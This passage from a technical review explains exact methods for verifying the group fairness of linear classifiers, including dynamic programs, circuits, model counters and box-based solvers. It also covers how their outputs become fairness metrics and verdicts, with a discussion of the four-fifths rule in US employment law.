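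The same work extends the method to general networks with a junction tree. This is a tree of overlapping clusters of variables, in which a variable that appears in two clusters also appears in every cluster between them. For a Bayesian network, each feature must also appear together with all its parents in at least one cluster. The treewidth is the size of the largest cluster minus one, so a chain has treewidth 1.

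The algorithm starts at the leaves and works towards the root. For each cluster, it computes the joint distribution of the variables the cluster shares with its parent and the total from all variables in its subtree that the parent doesn't contain. Where branches meet, it combines their totals by adding up the probabilities of every pair of totals that gives the same sum. At the root, only the distribution of the overall total remains.

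Ranking all n records takes O(n⁴ · 2^tw) time, where tw is the treewidth, or about n³ · 2^tw per record. A verifier would do one such calculation per group, which would take roughly n · W² · 2^tw time with totals spread over a range of W. The W² comes from combining branches, and it makes the calculation slow when weights are large, because a range of 3,000 gives nine million pairs for each combination of shared values. The simpler table is faster for a chain, or any network where a single pass carries few values. Junction trees are more useful for networks with many branches, where a single pass would have to carry several unfinished branches at once.

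### Probabilistic circuits

A probabilistic circuit represents a distribution as a graph of additions and multiplications, with simple one-variable distributions as inputs. If the inputs to each addition cover the same variables, and the inputs to each multiplication have no variables in common, then one pass through the circuit gives the probability of any combination of values for any subset of the variables, in time proportional to the circuit's size. People can learn such circuits directly from data, or compile them efficiently from Bayesian networks of bounded treewidth.

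In *Certifying Fairness of Probabilistic Circuits* (2023), Selvam, Van den Broeck and Choi used circuits that include the decision as a variable. They trained one on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, and found a gap of 0.183 between the compound groups with the highest and lowest probabilities of a favourable decision. The gap was 0.022 after they fully applied a method for removing bias from the data. Both gaps compare averages of the model's own probabilities, not the shares of people whose scores reach a threshold.

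A linear classifier needs a second circuit, f, with f(x) = 1 if the classifier accepts a person with features x and 0 otherwise. If g is the population circuit for group a, then

p(a) = Σₓ f(x) · g(x).

*Probabilistic Graph Circuits* (2025) defines conditions under which such an expectation is tractable. The main condition is that the two circuits are compatible, meaning that their multiplications split the variables in the same way. Wang, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits* that multiplying two compatible circuits takes time proportional to the product of their sizes. Summing over the variables afterwards takes time proportional to the size of the resulting circuit.

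The recursion table for independent features already gives a circuit for the classifier. Each entry adds two alternatives, and each alternative combines a value of one feature with an entry for the remaining features. The circuit therefore splits off one feature at a time, and a compatible population circuit must do so in the same order. A chain can be written as such a circuit. Multiplying the two circuits gives one node for each combination of i, t and the previous feature's value, which is the chain table derived above. For a chain, circuits are no more efficient than that table, but they could let a verifier use a population model learned as a circuit without first finding a Bayesian network for it.

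Finding the most favoured group with circuits takes more care. Wang and colleagues analyse the standard problem of marginal MAP, which maximises over some variables after summing over the others. They show that it can be solved in time proportional to the circuit's size if, among other conditions, every addition that involves the maximised variables has alternatives covering different values of those variables. For fairness, the alternatives must therefore contain different groups. The mistake that gave 0.85 above was to use a table that puts an ordinary feature before a sensitive one, which breaks this condition because the same groups appear in both branches.

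A standard marginal MAP solver's result would also depend on group size. If 90% of people belong to a group with an acceptance rate of 0.3 and 10% to a group with a rate of 0.8, the joint probabilities of membership and acceptance are 0.27 and 0.08. The solver would return the larger group, even though the smaller one is more favoured. Giving every group equal probability in the population circuit fixes this without changing any group's acceptance rate.

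Another approach replaces correlated features with independent coin tosses. In the example, people with P have Q if a coin with a 0.6 probability of heads comes up heads, and everyone else has Q if a second coin, with a 0.3 probability, does. The classifier and the network together then form one logical circuit with independent inputs. *Connecting Knowledge Compilation Classes and Width Parameters* (2018) shows that if such a circuit has bounded treewidth, computing the probability that its output is true takes time linear in the size of its tree decomposition, a structure like a junction tree. For arbitrary circuits the problem is #P-hard. A circuit for a linear classifier that keeps a running total in binary has to pass every digit of the total from one feature to the next, so weights with many digits increase the treewidth even when the population network is a simple chain.

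## Other exact methods and when to use them

FVGM's dynamic program handles only binary features and integer weights. Several other methods keep the original continuous features, and some allow side conditions that a single weighted sum cannot express. These methods differ mainly in their assumptions about the population and in how quickly the required computation grows.

### A formula for normal features

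The simplest case needs no search. Suppose that each feature follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) within each group, and that the features are independent there. A weighted sum of independent normal variables is also normal, so each group's scores follow a single bell curve. If feature i has mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ in group a, the ordinary features supply a score with mean m and standard deviation s, where

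m = w₁μ₁ + … + wₙμₙ and s = √(w₁²σ₁² + … + wₙ²σₙ²).

The positive-prediction probability is then

p(a) = Φ((m − τₐ) / s).

As before, τₐ is the threshold minus the points from the group's sensitive features. Φ(z) is the standard normal distribution function, the chance that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most z. Any spreadsheet can compute it.

Take the rule income + fitness ≥ 1, and let each feature have a standard deviation of 0.1 in both age groups. The total then has a standard deviation of √(0.01 + 0.01) = 0.141. If it averages 1.10 among younger applicants and 0.95 among older ones,

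p(under 40) = Φ(0.10 / 0.141) = Φ(0.71) = 0.76,

p(40 or over) = Φ(−0.05 / 0.141) = Φ(−0.35) = 0.36.

The demographic parity gap is 0.40 and the disparate impact ratio is 0.48. For the original insurance rule, with the bell curves used earlier to test its bins, the same formula gives a gap of 0.24 and a ratio of 0.86, and it needs no bins or rounding. Albarghouthi and colleagues give another test case for an implementation. If x has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and y has mean −1 and standard deviation 1, then x + y is at least 0 with probability Φ(−1/√5), or 0.32736.

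A group can be the most favoured without having the highest average score. Suppose a third group's total averaged 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its probability would be Φ(−0.25) = 0.40, higher than the older applicants' 0.36, because the wide spread puts more of its members above the threshold.

Correlation between features changes only the standard deviation. If ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between features i and j, with ρᵢᵢ = 1, then

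s² = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼσᵢσⱼρᵢⱼ.

In the example, a correlation of 0.5 between income and fitness raises s to 0.173 and changes the two probabilities to 0.72 and 0.39, giving a disparate impact ratio of 0.54. A correlation of −0.5 lowers s to 0.1 and changes the probabilities to 0.84 and 0.31, giving a ratio of 0.37. The averages are unchanged in both cases. This version of the formula requires the features to be jointly normal, which means that every weighted sum of them is normal. Features can each be normal without being jointly normal.

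Many classifiers mix continuous features with yes-or-no ones. If the two kinds are independent within a group, a verifier can use the table for the yes-or-no features and the formula for the rest. The table gives the distribution of their total T, and

p(a) = Σₜ Pr[T = t | a] · Φ((m + t − τₐ) / s).

Only the yes-or-no features need whole-number weights here.

The formula is exact for normal distributions, but these may fit real data poorly, as they did for capital gains in the Adult data. Only the score has to be close to normal, though, so a histogram of each group's scores is a quick check. The fit matters most near the threshold, which is in the upper tail for a group with a very low acceptance rate.

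### Turning the classifier into a logical formula

Justicia takes a logical formula that is true for exactly the people the classifier accepts and computes the probability that the formula is true. The formula must be written as a list of clauses, each of which is a list of alternatives, and it is true when every clause has at least one true alternative.

The rule P + Q + R − S ≥ 2 from the earlier sections accepts people who meet at least three of the four conditions P, Q, R and "not S". In other words, out of any two of the conditions, a person must meet at least one. That gives six clauses:

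(P or Q) and (P or R) and (P or not S) and (Q or R) and (Q or not S) and (R or not S).

Every variable also has a quantifier. A stochastic satisfiability solver takes the variables in order, and for each one it combines the formula's probability when the variable is true with its probability when the variable is false:

- for a random variable with probability p, it takes p times the first plus 1 − p times the second;
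- for an "exists" variable, it takes the larger of the two;
- for a "for all" variable, it takes the smaller.

Justicia treats ordinary features as random variables, and its two modes differ in how they handle the sensitive features. The one-by-one mode adds clauses that fix the group, such as "P" or "not P", and runs the solver once for each group. The faster mode puts the sensitive features first, with "exists" quantifiers, so one run finds the most favoured group. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3 for Q, R and S, that run sets P = 1 and returns 0.55, the same value as the dynamic program.

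As in FVGM, the sensitive features must come first. Otherwise the solver could choose a different group for each value of an ordinary feature.

One way to find the least favoured group would be to put "for all" quantifiers on the sensitive features. Ghosh and colleagues avoid this for practical reasons and use the fact that the group with the lowest chance of a yes has the highest chance of a no. They negate the formula, keep the "exists" quantifiers and subtract the maximum probability the solver finds from 1. In the example, the negated formula is true for people who fail at least two of the four conditions. The maximum is 0.86, at P = 0, so p_min = 1 − 0.86 = 0.14.

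Negating a formula clause by clause can produce exponentially many clauses. A standard transformation avoids this by adding helper variables, but Ghosh and colleagues find it generally more efficient to write a formula for the negative prediction directly. This is easy for a linear classifier with whole-number weights, because the negative prediction is another linear inequality, "total ≤ τ − 1".

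The clauses are the bigger problem for linear classifiers. If a rule requires at least 15 of 30 features, every set of 16 features must include at least one that the person has. Without helper variables, this takes one clause for each such set, or about 145 million clauses. FVGM's table for the same rule has at most 240 undecided entries. Helper variables that store partial totals make the formula far smaller, but it can still be large. In *Engineering an Exact Pseudo-Boolean Model Counter*, Yang and Meel (2023) translated 1,000 auction problems made of linear inequalities into clauses. The median size went from 91 variables and 9 inequalities to about 41,900 variables and 77,300 clauses.

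Justicia puts its helper variables last in the quantifier order, with "exists" quantifiers, because their values depend on the features. Even with these extra variables, Justicia took at most a second on the logistic regression classifiers that Ghosh and colleagues trained on four datasets.

Clauses suit decision trees much better, because a tree needs only one clause for each leaf that rejects. The insurance tree needs two: "not fit, or income at least 0.29" and "fit, or income at least 0.69".

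For a linear classifier, Justicia's faster mode adds little to the sign rule, since both use the same feature probabilities for every group. Justicia's one-by-one mode allows the probabilities to differ between groups, but so does running the table once per group.

### Counting without clauses

A pseudo-Boolean constraint is a linear inequality over yes-or-no variables with whole-number coefficients. An encoded linear classifier already has this form. Pseudo-Boolean model counters count the combinations of values that satisfy a set of these constraints, without translating them into clauses. A counter that accepts weights for each variable's values can return a probability instead of a count.

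Yang and Meel's counter, PBCount, turns each inequality into a decision diagram, a graph in which every node tests one variable and different paths can lead to the same node. It then multiplies the diagrams and removes the variables one at a time. To remove a variable, it multiplies the result for each of the variable's two values by that value's weight and adds the two products. With weights of p and 1 − p, this is the same step as FVGM's recursion for a random feature, so the two methods are closely related for a single inequality.

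PBCount has the advantage of handling several inequalities together. For example, a lender might require a minimum score and at least two of three documents, or a population model might rule out certain combinations of features. PBCount's weights can also handle the mutually exclusive bins discussed earlier. Suppose a feature has bins with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The user adds the constraint that exactly one bin indicator equals 1, and gives the indicator for bin i a weight of pᵢ when it is 1 and a weight of 1, rather than 1 − pᵢ, when it is 0. The three allowed combinations then have weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Justicia's random quantifiers cannot do this directly because their two weights must add up to 1.

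Yang and Meel tested PBCount on 3,473 counting problems, none of them about fairness. The problems covered sensor placement, auctions and knapsacks with several limits. With one processor core and an hour per problem, PBCount solved 1,513, while the best of three clause-based counters solved 1,013. The lead was small for sensor placement (638 against 625) and large for auctions (372 against 159).

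They also timed a single inequality with 30 variables, which is closer to a linear classifier. Its weights were powers of 2, 3 and 7, the largest being 823,543. One method of building the diagram computes every possible total first, which took about 7 seconds whatever the threshold. The other works down from the threshold and stops early when the outcome is certain. It took 0.005 seconds with a threshold of 10 and 46 seconds with a threshold of 100,000. When every weight was 1, the first method took about 0.004 seconds and the second usually took about a minute. The second method, as published, does not store results for reuse. FVGM also works down from the threshold but stores its results, so equal weights make its table small.

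Other work on counters includes *PBCounter* (2023), which focuses on weighted counting. *Towards Projected and Incremental Pseudo-Boolean Model Counting* (2024) covers incremental counting, which handles a series of slightly different problems. This would suit a verifier that changes only the threshold and the probabilities from one group to the next. *On Top-Down Pseudo-Boolean Model Counting* (2025) introduces PBMC, a prototype that assigns values to variables step by step instead of building diagrams as PBCount and PBCounter do.

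### Filling the accepting region with boxes

FairSquare works with the original continuous features. It treats each person as a point in a space with one dimension per feature, so the people a classifier accepts form a region. The probability of acceptance is the region's volume, weighted by how common each kind of person is.

Weighted volumes are hard to compute in general but easy for a box, which limits each feature to a range. If the features are independent, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities of its ranges. FairSquare therefore fills the accepting region with boxes:

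1. It works out which boxes lie entirely inside the region. For income + fitness ≥ 1, these are the boxes whose lowest income and lowest fitness add up to at least 1.
2. A solver for arithmetic formulas finds one such box, and FairSquare stretches it as far as possible in each dimension.
3. FairSquare adds the box's probability to a running total.
4. It adds a condition that later boxes must not overlap this one, and returns to step 2.

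The running total is a lower bound on the probability of a yes, and it can only rise. Doing the same for the rejecting region gives a lower bound on the probability of a no. Subtracting that from 1 gives an upper bound on the probability of a yes, which can only fall. FairSquare uses these bounds to bound the ratio between two groups, and stops when the ratio must lie on one side of the required value.

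The solver might keep finding boxes that are tiny or contain hardly anyone. To prevent this, FairSquare approximates each bell curve by a few flat steps and first looks for boxes that cover a large area under those steps. The approximation affects only the choice of boxes, because FairSquare calculates the probabilities it adds up from the real distributions.

Boxes have sides parallel to the axes, so they leave gaps along a slanted boundary, like a staircase against a ramp, and it takes many boxes to fill them. Suppose younger applicants' income and fitness both average 0.55 in the example, so their true probability of acceptance is 0.76. The best first box contains everyone with both features at 0.5 or more and has a probability of 0.48. Its counterpart on the rejecting side has a probability of 0.10, so the acceptance probability must lie between 0.48 and 0.90. Two more boxes on each side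 can narrow this range to 0.63 to 0.85. With about 30 narrow columns on each side, the range is about 0.74 to 0.78, and with 60 it is 0.75 to 0.77.

With n features, halving the remaining uncertainty takes about 2ⁿ⁻¹ times as many boxes, because the boundary has n − 1 dimensions. That is a factor of 2 for two features and 32 for six. A boundary perpendicular to one axis, like those in most decision trees, needs very few boxes.

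Albarghouthi and colleagues allowed each of FairSquare's two stages, the preparation of the formulas and the search for boxes, 900 seconds. The total times for their linear support vector machines, in seconds, were:

| Classifier | Independent features | Bayesian network | Network with education rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 variables | 3.2 | 5.4 | 17.0 |
| 4 variables | 3.5 | 16.4 | 53.8 |
| 4 variables, adjusted in favour of women | 3.8 | 18.9 | 96.6 |
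| 5 variables | 9.8 | 18.5 | unsolved |
| 6 variables | unsolved | unsolved | unsolved |

After 900 seconds, FairSquare had shown only that the ratio for the six-variable classifier with independent features was between 0.02 and 35.3. If those features were all normally distributed, the formula at the start of this section would have given the ratio immediately. The solved cases may also have been easy for their size. In the adjusted classifier, capital gain has almost all the weight, so the boundary is nearly perpendicular to the capital gain axis.

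The lower and upper encodings described earlier also divide people into boxes, one for each combination of bins. Six features with 100 bins each give 10¹² boxes. If the features are independent within each group, the dynamic program can add up the boxes' probabilities with a few million multiplications. It does this by merging all the boxes that leave a person needing the same number of points, whereas FairSquare handles its boxes one by one.

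#### Splitting boxes instead of searching for them

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) replaces the slow solver with repeated splitting. The program starts with one box that contains everyone and computes a lower and an upper limit on the classifier's score inside it. If these limits show that the classifier accepts everyone in the box, or rejects everyone in it, the program adds the box's probability to the corresponding total. Otherwise it splits the box in two. It works on the boxes with the highest probability first and can process many at once.

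For a neural network, the bounds on the score within each box are usually too loose, which causes extra splitting. For a linear classifier they are exact, because the lowest and highest scores in a box occur at its corners. The method still has to cover the slanted decision boundary with boxes, so its running time can still grow exponentially with the number of features.

The method works with any distribution for which the probability of a box has a closed form, including many Bayesian networks and mixtures of simpler distributions. For correlated normal features, the program writes them as weighted sums of independent normal variables and splits on those variables instead.

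Boetius and colleagues tested the program on neural networks, including the three small ones from FairSquare's benchmark. Within 15 minutes, it solved four more of these benchmark problems than FairSquare did. On the problems that both solved, its median time was 4 seconds, compared with 44 for FairSquare. They then built a harder benchmark from US census data, with one to eight features and a network of ten neurons. The program solved each version with up to seven features in less than half an hour. It could not solve the eight-feature version, which has 2.4 billion combinations of feature values, in an hour. Checking every combination was faster with up to three features.

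The program's bounds are provably valid, and it provably reaches a verdict eventually unless a quantity lies exactly on its threshold. However, the published version does not account for rounding errors in computer arithmetic. FairSquare also cannot settle exact ties, because no finite number of boxes fills a region with a slanted boundary.

### Integrating over slanted regions

Weighted model integration computes probabilities for slanted regions directly, without a staircase approximation. It splits the problem into cases according to which logical and linear conditions hold, integrates the population's density over the region for each case, and adds the results. *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration* (Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani, 2024) uses it to compute the ratio between two groups' acceptance rates and other properties, such as robustness to noise.

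The insurance rule shows what this gains over bins. With four bins per feature, the encoded rule accepted every younger applicant with an income between 0.5 and 0.75 and a fitness between 0.25 and 0.5, and rejected every older applicant in the same square. The original rule accepts only applicants above a slanted line through that square. If people are spread evenly over the square, that is 55% of the younger applicants and 41% of the older ones. The population model is still a four-by-four grid, but the classifier is no longer approximated.

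Most exact solvers of this kind require densities made of polynomial pieces, the simplest being constant over a square. Such pieces can approximate any density as closely as the user likes. Using bell curves directly usually requires random sampling, which makes the result approximate. The population model can also be a machine learning model, as long as its density has a suitable form.

In their main example, Morettin and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict from weekly hours, hourly wage and years of experience whether a person earns more than $35,000. They generated the data themselves, and in one version women had lower hourly wages. They modeled the population with a density estimation tree, which divides the feature space into boxes of constant density. As the network became more accurate on the biased data, the ratio of women's to men's acceptance rates fell drastically,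 although the network did not take sex as an input. They then timed a faster version of their verifier on neural networks and random forests, but did not test it on linear classifiers.

The amount of computation depends on the number of regions and how hard it is to integrate over each one. A linear classifier adds only one inequality, so most regions come from the population model. Exact integration becomes difficult as the number of continuous features grows, and the earlier hardness result for uniformly distributed features also applies here.

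*Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification* (Borca-Tasciuc, Guo et al., 2022) divides a network's inputs into regions with flat sides. Direct integration over these regions was too slow in more than two dimensions, so the paper lays a grid over them, computes the volume of each piece and multiplies it by the density at one grid point. This is faster but no longer exact, and 11 continuous features with ten divisions each would produce 10¹¹ grid cells.

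### Choosing a method

The normal formula is the first method to try when each group's scores roughly follow a bell curve. Users can also check the other methods against it by running them on normal features and comparing the answers. For most other linear classifiers, the dynamic program is the natural choice. It works best when features are independent within each group or when each feature depends on only a few others. Users who need guaranteed bounds can run it with lower and upper encodings.

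A pseudo-Boolean counter is worth the extra effort when the decision includes several inequalities or the population model has logical constraints. Justicia is a better choice for decision trees and short lists of rules. The box methods suit classifiers with a few continuous features whose distributions do not fit the formula, especially if the user only needs to know whether a metric passes a threshold and the metric isn't close to it. Weighted model integration is useful when a piecewise polynomial density describes the population well and binning the classifier would lose too much detail.

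| Method | Permitted features and distributions | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal formula | jointly normal features within each group | exact value | one short calculation per group |
| Dynamic program (FVGM) | yes-or-no or binned features; independent or in a Bayesian network | exact value for the encoded classifier | size of the weights and number of linked features |
| Justicia | yes-or-no features, independent within each group | exact value for the encoded classifier | size of the clause formula |
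| Pseudo-Boolean counter | weighted yes-or-no features, with linear side conditions | exact value for the encoded classifier | size of the decision diagrams |
| FairSquare | continuous or discrete features; distributions built from independent draws | lower and upper bounds that approach the exact value | number of boxes and time to find each one |
| Branch and bound | continuous or discrete features; Bayesian networks, mixtures and correlated normals | lower and upper bounds that approach the exact value, apart from rounding errors | number of boxes |
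| Weighted model integration | continuous and yes-or-no features; densities with polynomial pieces | exact value | number of regions and of continuous features |

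## Turning the probabilities into fairness metrics and a verdict

Once a verifier has the positive-prediction probabilities, it can calculate each metric with simple arithmetic. For the rule P + Q + R − S ≥ 2, the probabilities in the independent version are 0.55 and 0.14, so the gap is 0.41 and the ratio is 0.25. In the correlated version, where Q is more common among people with P, the probabilities are 0.65 and 0.105, so the gap is 0.545 and the ratio is 0.16. Both versions fail if the gap must be at most 0.15 or the ratio must be at least 0.8.

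In one passage, Ghosh and colleagues print the ratio upside down, as p_max / p_min, but still test whether it is at least 1 − ε. An FVGM implementation that followed this passage would pass every classifier, because the inverted ratio is never below 1 (it is 3.9 for the independent version). The formal definition avoids division by testing whether p_min ≥ (1 − ε) · p_max. A classifier that accepts nobody passes this test, although its ratio would be 0/0.

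### Equalised odds in two runs

Checking equalised odds takes one run for each true label. Suppose label 1 means a person is eligible, and Q is more common among eligible people. R and S keep their probabilities, so the probability of acceptance is 0.35 + 0.5 · Pr[Q] for people with P and 0.35 · Pr[Q] for people without P.

| True label | Pr[Q] with P | Pr[Q] without P | p(P) | p(not P) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
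| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.48 |

The equalised odds gap is 0.54, the larger of the gaps for the two labels. If half of the people with P and a quarter of those without it are eligible, the rows average to 0.65 and 0.105, as in the correlated version. The demographic parity gap is then 0.545, slightly larger than the gap for either label, because people with P are also more often eligible.

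The most favoured group can differ between the runs. Suppose a rule accepts everyone with Q, and that 90% of eligible people in group A and 70% in group B have Q, compared with 10% of ineligible people in A and 30% in B. The rule favours group A among eligible people and group B among ineligible people, with a gap of 0.2 each time. If half of each group is eligible, the rule accepts half of each group, so the demographic parity gap is 0 even though the rule makes fewer mistakes about group A. A verifier that reports only one pair of extreme groups would hide this reversal. A population model with the same feature probabilities for every group would not show it either, because the sign rule then picks the same groups for both labels.

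Both runs rely on the recorded labels. Suppose past assessors marked eligible people without P as eligible only if they had Q. Everyone in that group with a recorded label of 1 now has Q, so the rule accepts them with probability 0.35 instead of 0.21. The gap for label 1 falls from 0.54 to 0.40. The gap for label 0 rises slightly to 0.49 and becomes the metric. The assessors' bias makes the same classifier look fairer. In the extreme case, a classifier that reproduces biased labels perfectly has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in every group, so its equalised odds gap is 0. Demographic parity does not use labels, so it can still reveal the disparity.

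Ghosh and colleagues also use FVGM for a causal metric, path-specific causal fairness. The user chooses some features as mediators, and the verifier gives every group the mediator distribution of the most favoured group before computing the gap. With Q as the mediator in the correlated version, people without P would have Q with probability 0.6, the rule would accept 0.6 · 0.35 = 0.21 of them, and the gap would shrink from 0.545 to 0.44. For the insurance rule, with income and fitness as mediators and the bell curves used earlier, the gap would shrink from 0.62 to about 0.05. The metric does not settle whether an insurer may rely on income and fitness.

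### When the ratio and the gap disagree

The first two metrics are linked by

gap = p_max · (1 − ratio).

When p_max is small, the gap must be small too, however unequal the groups are. For a logistic regression classifier trained on the Adult census data, Ghosh and colleagues used Justicia to compare the sexes and found a ratio of 0.03 and a gap of 0.16. These figures imply that the probability of a positive prediction is about 0.165 for one sex and 0.005 for the other, a difference of about 33 times, yet the gap only just exceeds a tolerance of 0.15.

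The comparison by race gave a ratio of 0.23 and a gap of 0.09, which correspond to probabilities of roughly 0.03 for the least favoured race and 0.12 for the most favoured. The classifier passes a gap tolerance of 0.15 even though the least favoured race has less than a quarter of the most favoured race's chance. A classifier with a ratio of at least 0.8 can fail the same gap tolerance, but only narrowly, because its gap is at most 0.2.

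The ratio also depends on which outcome the user codes as 1. In the comparison by sex, the chances of a negative prediction are about 0.835 and 0.995. Their ratio is 0.84, so the same classifier would pass a requirement of 0.8 if a negative prediction were coded as 1. The gap is 0.16 under either coding. For a scarce benefit such as a job, the ratio of acceptance rates is usually more informative, while the gap is better for estimating how many people a disparity affects. Publishing p_max and p_min lets readers compute both.

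### Verdicts from lower and upper bounds

Some methods give only a range for each group's probability, as the lower and upper encodings and FairSquare's boxes do. If L(a) ≤ p(a) ≤ U(a) for every group a, the metrics have these limits:

- The gap is at least the highest L minus the lowest U, or 0 if that is negative. It is at most the largest value of U(a) − L(b) for two different groups a and b.
- The ratio is at least the smallest value of L(b)/U(a) for two different groups. It is at most the lowest U divided by the highest L, or 1 if that is smaller.
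- For equalised odds, the verifier finds the limits on the gap for each label, then takes the larger of the two lower limits and the larger of the two upper limits.

U and L must come from different groups because the gap is between two groups. If one group's probability lies between 0.1 and 0.9 and every other group's is exactly 0.5, the gap is at most 0.4. Subtracting the lowest L from the highest U would give 0.8, because both come from the first group.

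The verdict is "fair" if every value in the metric's range meets the requirement, "unfair" if none does, and "undecided" otherwise. With ten bins, the bounds for the insurance rule were 0.08 to 0.40 for older applicants and 0.74 to 0.96 for younger ones, so the gap lies between 0.34 and 0.88. The rule is unfair at a tolerance of 0.15, but at 0.5 the verdict would be undecided until narrower bins tightened the range. Equalised odds requires both labels' gaps to be small, so if the whole range for one label's gap is above the tolerance, the rule is unfair and no second run is needed.

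Checking a ratio of acceptance probabilities requires tighter bounds when acceptance is rare. Suppose two groups have estimated acceptance probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45, each accurate to within 0.01. Their ratio is between 0.86 and 0.94, which meets a minimum of 0.8. With estimates of 0.050 and 0.045 and the same accuracy, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.58 to 1, so these bounds don't settle whether it meets the minimum. The difference between the probabilities is at most 0.025, which passes easily.

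The bounds may also leave unclear which group is least favoured. It could be any group whose lower bound is no higher than the lowest upper bound, and a careful report lists all such groups.

Rounding can also make a verdict uncertain. Ghosh and colleagues report a ratio of 0.80 for one classifier on the COMPAS reoffending data. The unrounded value could be 0.796, which would fail the requirement, or 0.804, which would pass.

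### The four-fifths rule

The 0.8 requirement comes from US employment law. Four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978 (NT Lakis, *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*). Under the guidelines, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference can also count as such evidence if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on very few people.

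The rule is a screening test and does not define illegal discrimination. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, once a plaintiff has shown that a selection procedure causes a disparate impact, the employer has to prove that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity (National Law Review, *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda*, 2026). A verifier provides no evidence on either point. Its ratio also describes a modelled population, while the guidelines compare the rates at which an employer selected real applicants.

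The federal government has largely abandoned the guidelines. A 2025 executive order directed agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of disparate-impact law, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines reflect an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The government's personnel office removed references to them from its hiring regulations, effective 31 July. The Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, in *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026), withdrew the version for federal contractors, effective 26 October. Outside employment, the Federal Trade Commission has also abandoned disparate-impact cases, as reported in Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

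The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The commission does not appear to have published a final rule by early December.

None of this repeals Title VII. The National Law Review notes that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims, and that a growing number of jurisdictions require bias audits of automated hiring tools. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the disparate-impact provisions cover AI screening of job applicants. After the EEOC withdraws the guidelines, courts may still use the principles in them.

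A Supreme Court case could change the legal weight of such comparisons. Parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, allege that a race-neutral admissions policy for selective middle schools deliberately disadvantages Asian American children. Balingit (2026) reports in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* that the case was originally dismissed because Asian American students' share of places was at least as large as their share of applicants, which means their selection rate was at least as high as the overall rate. The justices agreed in October 2026 to decide whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination, and Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests that the ruling could affect employment law.

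The 0.8 threshold is still a convenient and widely understood benchmark for people using a verifier. Passing it has never guaranteed that a classifier is lawful, and in 2026 a classifier that fails it is more likely to face a private or state claim than a federal investigation.

### Adding sensitive features

The choice of groups can change the verdict as much as the choice of threshold. When Ghosh and colleagues went from 5 groups on Adult, defined by race alone, to 40, the ratio fell from around 0.9 to around 0.3, which turned a pass on the four-fifths test into a failure. The ratio also fell in most of their other datasets.

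The published chart does not name the classifier. It is evidently not the logistic regression described above, whose ratio by race was 0.23. The chart's starting value is much closer to the 0.82 that Justicia found for a decision tree. Part of the fall may be noise from small groups, but checking race and sex separately can also hide real disparities. For example, suppose the four groups are the same size, and a classifier accepts 60% of white men and Black women but 20% of white women and Black men. It accepts 40% of each race and 40% of each sex, so both separate checks give a ratio of 1, while the ratio across compound groups is 0.33.

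A linear classifier can favour men of one race and women of the other only if the ordinary features are distributed differently among the compound groups, because its weights for race and sex are added separately. The independent model assumes there are no such differences, and a group-conditional model can also miss them if it conditions on race and sex separately rather than on their combination.

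### Checking methods that reduce bias

Developers can run a verifier before and after applying a bias-reduction method. Ghosh and colleagues did this with two methods that change the training data. Reweighing gives each training example a weight so that the label is no longer related to the sensitive feature. For example, if 10 of 50 women and 30 of 50 men have high incomes, each high-income woman gets a weight of 2 and each high-income man a weight of two thirds, so the high-income women and the high-income men each count as 20 people. Optimised pre-processing edits features and labels at random, within limits on how far any person's data may change.

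In Justicia's results for logistic regression on the Adult dataset, reweighing raised the disparate impact ratio for race from 0.23 to 0.85, lowered the demographic parity gap from 0.09 to 0.01 and lowered the equalised odds gap from 0.13 to 0.03. For sex, the ratio rose from 0.03 to 0.61 and the demographic parity gap fell from 0.16 to 0.04. These figures imply that the probability of a favourable prediction fell from about 0.165 to about 0.10 for the more favoured sex and rose from about 0.005 to about 0.06 for the other. Despite this improvement, the classifier still fails the four-fifths test for sex, which requires a ratio of at least 0.8.

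Reweighing worked less well in other cases. On COMPAS by sex, it raised the logistic regression's ratio from 0.48 to 0.80 but also raised its equalised odds gap from 0.17 to 0.19. For the decision tree on Adult by race, it lowered the ratio from 0.82 to 0.60, which turned a pass into a fail. Balancing the training data does not guarantee that a classifier trained on it will be fair, so each retrained classifier needs its own check.

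Ghosh and colleagues later used FVGM to test the same two methods on Adult, and their results differ from Justicia's. The table compares the changes measured with each tool. A rise in the ratio or a fall in either gap is an improvement.

| Sensitive feature and method | Ratio: Justicia | Ratio: FVGM | Parity gap: Justicia | Parity gap: FVGM | Equalised odds gap: Justicia | Equalised odds gap: FVGM |
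|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, reweighing | +0.62 | +0.53 | −0.08 | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| Race, optimised pre-processing | +0.36 | +0.57 | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Sex, reweighing | +0.58 | +0.96 | −0.12 | −0.15 | −0.28 | −0.08 |
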